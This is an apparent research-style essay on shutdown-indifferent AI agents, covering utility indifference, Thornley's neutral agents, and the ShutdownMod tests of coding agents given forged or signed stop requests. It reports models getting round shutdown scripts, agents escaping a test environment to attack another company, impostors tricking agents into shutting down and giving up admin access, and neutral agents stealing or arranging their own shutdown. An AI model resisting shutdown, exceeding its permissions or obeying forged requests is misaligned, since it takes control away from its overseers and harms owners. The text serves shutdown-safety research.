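# How much unwanted shutdown costs when an AI agent does not resist being stopped

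## What a shutdown-indifferent agent is, and the dispute over unwanted shutdown

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code, sending email, moving money or operating a machine. The people who deploy an agent need to be able to stop it, and the difficulty of building one that reliably lets them is called the shutdown problem. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) says the agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

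One family of proposals meets these requirements by making the agent indifferent to shutdown. A shutdown-indifferent agent will not give up anything to cause, prevent or delay its own shutdown. The authorised operator, meaning the person or body entitled to stop the agent, then keeps control even if the agent's goals turn out to be wrong. But the agent also won't give up anything to stop a hacker, a clumsy technician or a faulty alarm from shutting it down. How much less useful this makes the agent depends on how often such shutdowns happen, how much is lost each time, and what else an attacker could have done.

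### Why an agent might resist

The standard example is an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Utility indifference* explains why this agent would resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. The agent predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if someone switches it off, so it favours actions that make this less likely. Writing a shutdown function into the program fails for the same reason. If the agent can edit its own code and still searches for ways to make more paperclips, it will find that deleting the function is one of them. Thornley's theorems make the worry more precise. Given a few assumptions that look harmless, an agent will often try to keep people from pressing the shutdown button, or to get them to press it, even if it must sacrifice something to do so, and more patient agents will sacrifice more.

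A better attempt puts shutdown into the agent's goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent with two utility functions, or rules for scoring outcomes. An ordinary rule applies unless somebody presses the shutdown button, in which case a rule that rewards shutting down applies. The problem is the relative size of the scores. Suppose ordinary work is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that the operator presses the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 55 points on average. If jamming the button takes one point off the value of ordinary work and cuts the chance of a press to 10%, jamming it is worth 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 10, or about 90 points, so the agent jams it. Raising the reward for shutdown to 200 reverses the incentive, because the agent now gains by getting someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues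 point out that such an agent might do harm on purpose to provoke its programmers into stopping it.

### Utility indifference

The idea of balancing the two scores goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it at the slightest hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI counted its own destruction as exactly as good as a successful defection, it would have no reason to do this, since a plan that ignores the detonator is simpler and less likely to fail. This adjustment is attractive because nobody has to understand or repair the AI's other goals.

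The adjustment is a correction to the scores. Armstrong ties the detonation to a chance event X, ideally a quantum measurement, which can come out as 1 (the explosives very probably go off) or 0 (they do not). Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Write U(E₁) for the average score of those in which X comes out as 1 and U(E₀) for the average of those in which it comes out as 0. Every world with X = 1 then gets a new score v in place of its old score u:

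v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

The two averages are now equal, so the AI gains nothing by making either outcome more likely. Its preferences among worlds within each group do not change.

In the button example, the correction adds 90 points to the value of shutdown, so the outcome is worth 100 whether or not the button is pressed. Leaving the button alone is now worth 100 and jamming it is worth 99, because jamming still uses up one point and no longer brings any benefit. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that such an agent will not give up any value, however small, to change the probability of a press. The calculation does not depend on who presses the button, so the agent would also lose a point and gain nothing by blocking an intruder.

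They also prove that, until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody ever will. So it seems the agent would spend no effort preparing its work for a sudden stop. If so, indifference can increase the work lost in a halt, the time needed to restart, and any harm done while the system is stopped, as well as the number of halts.

Indifference was never all that these researchers hoped for. *Corrigibility* sets out a wish list for an agent that accepts correction:

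- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

An agent with corrected scores falls well short of this. If it were writing the control software for a fleet of construction machines, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make those machines obey a stop command. It can also acquire a reason to stop itself. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss that is worth 10 points to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. The agent values watching the coin at 5 points, the average of the two outcomes. It values building a small arm that presses the shutdown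 button on tails at 10, because it considers only the worlds in which the button stays unpressed, and in all of those the coin has come up heads. Such an agent would arrange its own shutdown whenever things went badly, which its owner probably would not want.

The item about repairs matters most for unwanted shutdown. A stop button that any stranger can press is faulty, as is one that does nothing, and an agent that met the whole wish list might be expected to report it. A merely indifferent agent has no reason to. Adding the repair item back is hard, because an agent that works to secure its stop button is working to change when it shuts down, and its designers must then trust its judgement about which stops are genuine. Indifference was appealing because it required no such trust. Later designs keep this advantage but achieve indifference in a different way. One example is the "neutral"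 agent of Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, which never gives up anything to change the chances of being shut down at one time rather than another.

### How likely is resistance in the first place?

If agents would not resist shutdown anyway, making them indifferent to it has little benefit and isn't worth any drawbacks. Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether agents would resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual case is too quick to infer from the fact that staying on helps with most goals that agents will refuse to be stopped when catastrophe looms. An agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would set back many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to a well-known formal argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues.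 It argues that what most possible goals would favour reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

The experiments are open to both readings. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to almost nothing in two of them, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind removed the behaviour from three leading models by spelling out how to comply. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, treats resistance as established fact. He cites the same experiments and a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the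 systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents escaped containment, which is not quite the same as refusing to stop. Perez grants that the laboratory dilemmas are stylised and that nobody has real-world base rates.

Tests of obedience cannot settle the question either. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for checking whether agents comply with stop requests, would give a perfect score to an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one. So agents can resist shutdown, and clear instructions often prevent this in the models tested, but we can infer little from this evidence about more capable agents with goals of their own. Thorstad concludes that designs such as Thornley's carry a "safety tax", a loss of performance that may not be justified. Thorstad means the good an agent forgoes when it will not act to prolong its own work. Unwanted shutdowns would cause further losses.

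### Attack, accident and false alarm

An unwanted shutdown is any stop that the authorised operator did not intend or would not endorse. Such stops differ in their cause. In an attack, or adversarial shutdown, someone without the right to stop the agent does so on purpose. In an accident, nobody means to stop it, as when the power fails or a technician halts the wrong process. In a false alarm, an automatic check triggers a stop when nothing is wrong.

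Unwanted shutdowns have different causes, and the cause affects how much is lost. An attacker, unlike a power cut, has a motive and other options, and reacts to defences. The operator largely sets the rate of false alarms by choosing how sensitive the checks are. The case for letting an agent resist is weakest for false alarms, because an agent that could overrule a mistaken check could also overrule a correct one.

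### The claim

The case for taking unwanted shutdown seriously is strongest when the shutdown is an attack. An attack can take few resources, be hard to trace, and stop every copy of a system at once, and an indifferent agent will not defend itself.

Anderson and Fuloria made much the same complaint about electricity meters in 2010. The world's energy utilities were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters with a remote off switch, mainly so that they could move customers who did not pay to a prepayment tariff. This created a single point from which somebody could black out a country, and Anderson and Fuloria's paper, *Who controls the off switch?*, called it a significant new cyber-vulnerability. The Light Blue Touchpaper post announcing the paper, also titled *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), put the British total at 47 million meters and warned that the nation's enemies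 might use the switch to turn off the lights.

Perez uses an escalator's emergency stop button to illustrate the problem of traceability. Anyone present can press it, so some people may do so as a prank, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did. An unnecessary stop can injure riders.

AI agents may be even easier for outsiders to stop. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents running in a live laboratory environment. One researcher posed as an agent's owner in a new private conversation, and the agent complied with a request to shut down. The agent had correctly checked the impostor's identity in an earlier channel, but its suspicion did not carry over to the new one.

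Perez gives an example of a shutdown that affected every copy at once. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide service did not return until 1 July. No attacker was involved, but anyone who could forge or force such a decision at a single company could also cut off every user.

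### The reply

An opposing argument is that anyone who can reach an agent's stop mechanism can often do worse with the same access, by stealing its data, corrupting its work, or redirecting it to serve the attacker. Stopping the agent is about the mildest attack available, because the owner notices when the work stops and can usually restart the agent. A quietly redirected agent may go on doing damage for months. On this view, money spent protecting the stop mechanism would be better spent keeping attackers out of the system.

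*Agents of Chaos* provides good evidence that an unwanted shutdown can come with worse harms. In one test, an impostor used a false identity to get an agent to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and hand over administrative access. The shutdown was the least serious of these for the owner. In another test, an outsider talked an agent into agreeing to leave its chat server, and the agent kept promising to leave for more than an hour. Its owner reversed this with one message. These were staged tests on a handful of agents with few safeguards, so they don't show how often shutdown and worse harms occur together.

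The reply is vulnerable because it depends on the stop mechanism sharing an access point with the agent's other controls. Designers often give a stop its own channel and make it easy to reach, because in an emergency the nearest person may have no password. Someone who presses an escalator's stop button, for example, gains no other control over the motor. The better an operator separates the stop from the agent's other controls, the less an intruder who reaches it can do besides stopping the agent, and the more the original claim applies.

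A halt is also not always reversible. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal arrives while it is running heavy machinery on a building site, where letting go of the controls at once could endanger people nearby. Perez writes that a chemical plant contains heat and pressure while it runs, and that an abrupt stop can release them. The argument that halting is mild depends on the system having a safe state, in which people can leave it without its causing harm. Some systems can reach that state easily, while others need a long and orderly sequence of steps.

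### Putting numbers on it

Two simple formulas help to keep the argument straight. Neither comes from the literature; they are a framing adopted here. The expected loss from not resisting, over a year say, is a sum over the three causes:

expected loss = sum over causes of (rate of stop attempts × share a resisting agent could have prevented × cost of a halt)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent faces two attacks a year, each causing a halt that costs $10,000, and that it could have fended off half of them. The preventable attacks then cost $10,000 a year. Ten accidents at $500 each, one in ten of them preventable, add $500, and two hundred false alarms at $40 each, a quarter of them preventable, add $2,000. The total is $12,500 a year. The accident figure is the most doubtful, because an agent can do little to resist a power cut or another stop that cuts off its computing power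 from outside. The formula also leaves out what a resisting agent would cost by fighting off a stop that its operator wanted. Avoiding that cost is the reason for building indifferent agents.

For attacks, the cost of a halt can overstate the loss, because an attacker who cannot stop the agent may do something else. Call the most damaging thing the attacker could do with the same access, if shutdown were unavailable, the next-best attack. An attacker who always picks the most damaging option does whichever is worse while the stop channel is open, and is left with the next-best attack once it is closed. So closing the channel saves:

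saving = max(0, damage from stopping − damage from the next-best attack)

Suppose an unwanted stop costs the owner $10,000. If the attacker's best alternative attack would cost the owner $200,000, the attacker would choose it over the stop anyway, so blocking the stop saves nothing. If the alternative would cost only $1,000, blocking the stop saves $9,000. The reply in effect assumes that most real cases are like the first.

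The formula fails when attackers do not pick the most damaging option, and many would not. They may prefer an attack that is easy, quiet or deniable. A prankster, a resentful former employee or a business rival may want a brief stoppage that looks like a fault rather than a theft that brings in the police. Suppose the attacker in the $200,000 case chooses the stop because it takes five minutes. If closing the channel makes the attacker give up, the owner saves the full $10,000, whereas the formula gave a saving of zero. If the attacker turns to the next-best attack instead, the owner is $190,000 worse off than if the stop had stayed open. Which of these happens depends on who the attackers are, which cannot be worked out from the damage figures.

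Closing the shutdown channel also has a drawback, because the authorised operator uses it too. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority once didn't publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

When a better design prevents an accident or false alarm from stopping the agent, no other attack takes its place, whereas a hacker who fails to stop the agent might steal its files instead. So however strong the reply is for hackers, it doesn't reduce the harm from accidental shutdowns and false alarms.

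## A proposed design: the agent that is neutral about when it is shut down

Thornley's design lets us quantify what is lost when an agent doesn't resist shutdown, because it specifies exactly what the agent will and won't give up resources to achieve. Neutrality is meant as a backstop that keeps the agent stoppable even if developers fail both to give it the right goals and to train in a dependable aversion to resisting shutdown. The January 2026 version of the paper does not treat unauthorised shutdown as a separate problem, and an earlier forum post by Thornley describes the task as designing an agent that leaves its shutdown button "operational and within our control". But we can adapt the examples in both so that a stranger controls the button.

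### Preferences between lives of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X over Y, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. For example, suppose a POST agent's job is to add money to its user's bank account. If two trajectories both end after one step, the agent picks the one that earns more. But it has no preference between a one-step trajectory that earns $5 and a two-step trajectory that earns $500.

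Lacking a preference between two lives in this way is different from rating them as equal. If the agent rated them equal, a slight improvement to either would make it prefer that one, and it would then have a reason to seek or avoid an early stop. Utility indifference deals with this by correcting the scores until they are equal. Under POST, no improvement, however large, makes the agent prefer a life of one length to a life of another. Thornley compares this to choosing ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single scale of scores can represent this, since pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint. The comparison is imperfect, because a bad enough mint would make anyone prefer pistachio, whereas the agent never gains a preference between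 lives of different lengths.

To train this neutrality, developers would have the agent repeat a task many times, wipe its memory between rounds, and cut its reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown. An agent that cannot remember its earlier choices does best by picking the length at random. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this method in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). In settings unlike those used in training, their agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

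The researchers' measure of usefulness leaves out what an owner loses when a game ends early. As Thorstad explains, some of the agents collected coins on a grid where certain moves made the game last longer. The researchers divided the coins an agent collected by the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game ten. An agent that plays each half the time and collects every coin averages 5.5 coins, but it gets the same perfect score as an agent that always plays the long game and collects ten. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

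### From random choice to neutrality

Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces a choice in which it would pick at random whether to obey a stop order. The agent cannot be certain how long it will run, so every length has some probability whatever it does. Its options are therefore gambles over the same set of lengths with different odds. For example, one option might carry a 99% chance of an early stop and another a 1% chance.

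The next principle, which Thornley calls Neutrality, is that an agent with no preference among lengths will not give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to choose the flavour, and the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. If you have no preference among the flavours, you keep your dollar. More precisely, Neutrality applies to two options under which the same lengths are possible. If one option is at least as good as the other for every length, and better for at least one, the agent always picks it, however much the odds of the lengths differ.

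Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips and sees that people want to shut it down. The agent can let them, or it can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown much less likely.

| Option | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

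An ordinary agent resists because resisting yields more paperclips on average. A neutral agent instead compares the options separately for an early stop and a late stop. In both cases, allowing the stop yields one more paperclip than resisting, so the neutral agent allows it.

Thornley's agent has the wrong goals and the people at the button are entitled to press it, so this is the result we want. Now suppose that the owner runs a paperclip business and the person at the button is a hostile stranger. None of the numbers change, and the agent still allows the stop. The owner gets 1.2 paperclips on average instead of 1.8, a loss of 0.6, or a third of what resistance would have secured. Resisting would have cut the chance of an early stop by 80 percentage points and so saved 1.6 paperclips on average, at a cost of one. (The formula for expected loss in the previous section leaves out what resistance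 costs, so it overstates the loss in cases like this.)

The loss grows with the value of the remaining work. If the second step were worth 1,000 paperclips instead of two, allowing the stop would yield 101 on average and resisting would yield 900. The neutral agent would still allow the stop. Thorstad makes the same point about the coin game, where adding coins to the longer game can make the loss as large as you like.

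Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, jailed or not, they would rather have kept the money. The tax dodger overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, from the decision theorist J. M. Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather have kept the $10, but you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley argues that the neutral agent does not make this mistake, because it does not prefer a longer life to a shorter one, whereas you do prefer paying and keeping your windscreen to saving $10 and losing it. I think this successfully defends the agent's consistency. But when the person at the button is a vandal, the owner does prefer the agent to have the longer life, so from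 the owner's point of view the agent is behaving like the tax dodger.

The windscreen case also points to an advantage of neutrality. A criminal who threatens to shut down a neutral agent unless it hands over money will get nothing, because the agent won't pay to change its chances of being shut down. The criminal would have to threaten the owner instead.

### Long-term work

Neutrality leaves many everyday choices open. Suppose that an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first option is better if someone stops it early and the second is better if nobody does, so neither wins for every length. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and some further assumptions about consistent choice. Write u(X, n) for the expected value of option X if the agent's life has length n. An ordinary agent multiplies each u(X, n) by the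 probability of length n given X and adds up the results. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves out the probabilities:

value of X = sum over possible lengths n of u(X, n)

The quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

Although the agent leaves out the probabilities of different lengths of life, developers can still give those lengths different weights. For example, they can set the scales so that an extra dollar in a short life counts for half as much as an extra dollar in a long one. The agent then acts as if the short life were half as likely. Whatever the weights, it acts as if they were probabilities it could not change. Thornley suggests imagining how you would live if you were certain you could not change your chance of dying at any moment. You would still invest for the future, but you would see no point in trying to live longer.

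### Stop signals and collisions

Even if you didn't care when you died, you would presumably still look before crossing the road, because an injury would be bad for you. Thornley gives a similar answer to the worry that a neutral robot would wander into traffic. Shutdown can be defined as receiving a particular signal that tells the agent to shut itself down. A robot wrecked by a car has not received that signal, so its life continues in the technical sense, though it achieves nothing. The agent can therefore compare that life with an unharmed life of the same length and prefer the unharmed one.

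In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot is certain to receive the shutdown signal at step 5. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has a 50% chance of producing one unit of value in each of the four steps before the signal and a 50% chance of producing nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it produces nothing in the first step but is sure to produce one unit in each of the other three, for a total of 3. It therefore waits, giving up the chance to produce value in the first step to avoid being disabled.

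The robot could likewise spend resources to avoid a vandal with a crowbar or a thief who wants its battery. It would not spend any to block a stranger who sends a copy of its stop signal, even if the owner would lose just as much. An attacker who knows this will send the signal. Among accidents, a neutral agent can guard against a power cut, but not against a technician who sends the stop command to the wrong machine. It also can't guard against a false alarm, in which an automatic check sends a real stop signal for a bad reason.

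This distinction can also work against the owner. If the stop button is broken and the operator reaches for the power cable, the agent has received no signal and might treat the operator as it treats the car. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down, because the agent might block one by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the button. The agent would be neutral about all of them only if each counted as the signal, and each would also give a stranger another way to stop the agent.

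One possible repair is to count only a signal from the authorised operator as shutdown. A forged signal would then be an obstacle like any other, and the agent could use resources to avoid it. But the design still needs a way to tell real signals from forged ones. *ShutdownMod*, the compliance test mentioned earlier, lets agents validate a stop request before they decide whether to halt. If a fixed check such as a digital signature decides which signals are real, the agent stays neutral about every signal that passes, including one sent with a stolen key or by a deceived operator. If the agent decides for itself, an agent with bad goals, which neutrality was especially meant to protect us from, could classify a genuine order as a forgery and resist it.

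A commenter on Thornley's forum post doubts that an agent can ignore shutdown while caring about every other obstacle, including hostile agents. The commenter calls this irrational because the two categories overlap so much in meaning. Thornley replies that incomplete preferences allow this combination. That answers the charge of irrationality, but leaves open how a trained agent would behave when a hostile agent sends the stop signal.

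Owners can recover some protection against unwanted shutdown by asking the agent for it. A neutral agent won't give anything up to change its odds of being stopped, but it will do work that it values regardless of how long it runs. If it values carrying out its user's requests, and the user asks it to fit a lock to its own stop button, fitting the lock fulfils the request even if nobody ever touches the button. The earlier post gives some reason to expect the agent to do such work honestly. Thornley imagines an agent with a trained urge to repair its stop button, where the repair requires connecting ten wires but connecting nine satisfies the urge. An agent that wants to keep running has a strong reason to connect only nine, since the button then stays broken. A neutral agent has no such reason, provided that the full repair takes no more effort or resources than the fake one.

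Giving the agent a general preference for keeping strangers away from the button would be riskier than making specific requests. Thornley's design must exclude only preferences that value resisting shutdown for its own sake, and this preference would be one of them if it ever extended to the operator. But somebody has to think of the specific requests. A neutral agent that comes across an unguarded stop button will not use any resources to guard it unless it has some other reason to.

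### Provoking a stop

A person who believed that nothing could change their chance of dying might take terrible risks, and Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in a similar way. Suppose that the money-making agent can work or steal. Working earns $1 and carries a 1% chance of an early stop. Stealing earns $2 and carries a 99% chance. If the agent survives, it earns another $100 either way. The owner's expected money is:

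- Work: 0.01 × $1 + 0.99 × $101 = $100
- Steal: 0.99 × $2 + 0.01 × $102 = $3

Stealing yields a dollar more whether the stop comes early ($2 against $1) or late ($102 against $101), so the neutral agent steals. It gives up $97 of its owner's expected money to gain one extra dollar.

The operator wants this stop because the agent is stealing. But the agent would make the same calculation if a legitimate method earned a dollar more and looked like a break-in to an automatic monitor. It would use that method, and a false alarm would cost the owner $97 on average.

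The rate of unwanted stops therefore depends partly on the agent's own conduct. An ordinary agent can harmlessly reduce that rate by not alarming anyone, and most owners would be glad if it did. A neutral agent will not make even the smallest sacrifice to do so.

In the earlier post, Thornley argues that an agent cannot be cautious without also resisting shutdown. Suppose people dislike what an agent is doing and are about to shut it down. It can focus on its work, earning $2 and almost certainly being stopped, or spend some effort disabling the shutdown button, earning $1 and probably surviving. The payoffs follow the same pattern as in the choice between working and stealing. If the agent considers only the money earned at each step and how likely it is to run for each length of time, it must treat the two choices alike, so an agent that leaves the button alone must also steal. Thornley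 concludes that "shutdownable agents are necessarily reckless". The argument assumes that the agent cares only about money. An agent that also disliked theft could work honestly and still leave the button alone, and Thornley's proposed remedy relies on this.

Outsiders could exploit this recklessness. Thornley lists as an unresolved issue the possibility that other agents might get neutral agents to do undesirable things for very small payments. For example, a business rival could offer the money-making agent one dollar for an errand that is almost certain to trip the monitor. With the same odds as before, the agent accepts, and the resulting shutdown costs the owner $97. Securing the stop mechanism would not have helped, because the rival did not forge a signal or tamper with the mechanism.

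Neutral agents can even arrange their own shutdown. Because they judge each length of life separately, they can raise the average value of their long lives by making sure they live long only when things are going well. This is why the agent in the earlier example builds an arm to press its own button after an unlucky coin toss. Thornley expects that an agent able to do this cheaply and unnoticed would probably commit itself to shutting down at once unless it received the very best news, and calls this "fairly benign". It is benign for safety, but an owner who wanted the work done would count it as an unwanted stop. Thornley expects costs to discourage this behavior. In one example, an agent can build a robot that will make its shutdown less likely if a coin toss goes well. If the robot is free, it raises the average earnings of the agent's longest lives from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent builds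 it. If the robot costs $1, the average with the robot is only $2.33, so the agent doesn't build it.

### Can retraining solve the problem?

Thornley offers three replies to the charge of recklessness. First, any method that doesn't make agents do exactly what we want will lead to some choices we dislike. Second, the damage from a neutral agent's bad choices is limited, because it lets us shut it down. Third, we can then retrain it. If developers teach the agent to dislike theft, so that the value of stealing at the first step falls from 2 to 0, working becomes better than stealing for every length, and the agent works. They can repeat this for each new kind of bad behaviour.

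These are good replies when the agent should have been stopped, but they are weaker when the stop is a false alarm. Being able to stop the agent doesn't limit the damage if the stop itself causes it. Retraining may have nothing to correct, because a faulty sensor can halt an agent that has done nothing unusual. If the agent's methods did set off the alarm, developers can teach it to avoid them, but they may have to suffer at least one damaging halt to discover each trigger. They would also be training the agent to give up useful and legitimate methods to suit a bad monitor, so it will often make more sense to repair the monitor.

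Developers cannot fix this by penalising a neutral agent whenever it gets itself stopped early, because the penalty falls equally on all lives of the same length and cancels out when the agent compares them. Suppose developers subtract $50 from the value of every life that ends early. If the stop comes early, working is now worth −$49 and stealing −$48, so stealing is still a dollar better. Developers must instead penalise what the agent did before the stop. They could penalise it for setting off alarms, including those that do not lead to a stop, but this would give it a reason to hide from the monitor as well as to behave less suspiciously.

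Retraining helps even less when a stranger forges the shutdown signal, because the agent made no bad choice. Training it to resist forged signals would again require it to tell strangers from operators.

### Preparing for a stop

An agent that does nothing to prevent a stop can still limit the damage by finishing urgent tasks first or handing over its work in stages. Only some indifferent agents have a reason to do this. Armstrong's corrected scores produce an agent that behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, and Thornley puts a later design by Koen Holtman in the same class.

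Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer for agents that maximise a score. In his example, an agent runs a car factory and gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. When the public decides to end petrol car production, it presses a button, and petrol cars then score −2. Without the safety layer, the agent builds nine petrol cars at a time instead of ten and uses the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. As in the earlier button example, a larger reward after the press can cancel this incentive, but too large a reward reverses it. Holtman builds on Armstrong's insight that the agent can calculate the reward needed to cancel the incentive when the button is pressed, so nobody has to guess it in advance.

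In Holtman's mathematical model, the button works the same way whoever presses it. The model treats people, their institutions and the weather alike, as physical processes that affect what happens next. Holtman defines a corrigible agent more narrowly, as one that does not resist "authorized parties", which seems to leave room for resisting everyone else. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", and the paper leaves open how an agent should behave after a successful attack.

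Thornley makes two complaints about designs of this type. The first is that the agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. Holtman's results are evidence against this, since the agents in that paper acquire an incentive to protect key parts of their safety layer. The second complaint, which matters more for the losses from unwanted shutdown, is that the agents will make long-term investments even when someone is extremely likely to stop them before the investments produce a return.

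Suppose an agent is writing a report worth $20. It can pause to send the client the first half, worth $10, but the pause costs $1. If someone stops the agent halfway, the owner has $9 if it sent the first half and nothing if it didn't. If nobody stops it, the owner has $19 if it paused and $20 if it didn't. An agent that acts as if shutdown were impossible compares $19 with $20 and never pauses. A neutral agent that gives equal weight to being stopped halfway and to finishing compares 9 + 19 = 28 with 0 + 20 = 20, so it sends the first half, without trying to make a stop less likely.

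A neutral agent's caution depends on the weights its developers chose. In this example, it sends the first half only if early stops have more than 10% of the total weight. Because Neutrality+ leaves out the actual probabilities, the weights stay the same when the risk changes. Suppose developers set the weight of an early stop at 1%, which is accurate until a wave of attacks raises the true risk to 50%. An ordinary agent that noticed the attacks would start sending its work in stages, for an average of $14. The neutral agent would carry on as before, for an average of $10, until someone retrained it. Developers could give early stops too much weight from the start. This would cost about 90 cents per report while the risk was 1% and save $4 per report during the attacks, so it would be worthwhile if attacks were at all common.

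Another difficulty is getting the agent to do work that becomes valuable only after a restart. In the earlier post, Thornley considers how to keep neutral agents from building helpers that refuse to shut down, and suggests training the agents not to care about anything that happens after their own shutdown. Such an agent would still send the client half a report, because the client benefits immediately. But it would have no reason to save a file that lets its successor resume the job, even though such files can make a halt much less disruptive. Developers would have to treat saving the file as a separate task and reward the agent when it does so.

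## Fake stop requests planted in the files of coding agents

The losses in the examples so far are invented. Researchers can get some real numbers by showing coding agents a stop request and counting how often they stop. These agents run on commercial language models and are not neutral in Thornley's sense, but they are relevant because a stop request can reach them as text, mixed in with files and program output that strangers may have written.

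In October 2026, Param Biyani, Elliott Thornley and colleagues released *ShutdownMod*, the compliance test mentioned earlier, with results for seven models. The researchers take a record of an agent at work, cut it off partway, add a stop request, and ask a model for its next reply. The model need not be the one that produced the record. The model's commands never run, so the test measures whether it decides to stop, not whether it actually halts.

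The researchers took records of 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults to repair in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 consists of jobs done by typing commands, and SWE-chat is a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers tried six stop requests at ten points in every record, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. One request just said to stop now. The others gave a reason or a source: an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, an outage, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, or a nearly exhausted budget for processing text.

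### Signed stop requests

In the main experiment, the models could use a digital signature to tell a real stop order from a fake one. A digital signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the message, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The signature covered the wording of the request, the task, and the time of issue, so an attacker could not reuse an old order to stop a different task. Before the request arrived, each model received a short string identifying the operator's key. The model could then stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a separate program to check the signature. It did not have to check before stopping.

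Under these conditions, the models postponed stopping, refused or kept working in only 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests and 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks with no signature, no checking program and no mention of a trusted operator, using one stopping point for each task and wording. In these runs, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in 23.0% of the Terminal-Bench tests, compared with 0% when signatures were available, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 47.5%, compared with 11.7%.

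These pairs of figures exaggerate the difference, because the researchers counted differently in the two conditions. Some replies neither stopped nor did any work, for instance because they were empty or malformed. Such replies counted as non-compliance only in the runs without signatures. A fairer comparison counts every failure to stop in both conditions:

| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Non-compliance, with signatures | All failures to stop, with signatures | All failures to stop, without signatures |
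|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Six of the seven models still stopped more reliably with signatures. DeepSeek did much worse, perhaps because it struggled with the extra rules about how to reply. A fifth of its replies neither stopped nor did any work. On SWE-bench, Fable 5's apparent increase from 0.1% to 3.7% almost disappears, because it failed to stop in 2.9% of the tests with signatures.

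It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from checking. Each signed request ended with a line saying it was a signed order from the operator, and some models seem to have trusted that line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of its Terminal-Bench tests but successfully checked the request in only 6.9%. An attacker could add the same line to a forged request. Every request in these runs was genuine, so we don't know whether the models would have looked for a bad signature or how they would have responded to one.

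A neutral agent would have no reason to check whether a stop request is real unless its owner had made checking part of the job, because checking takes a step the agent could have used for its task.

### Planted stop requests

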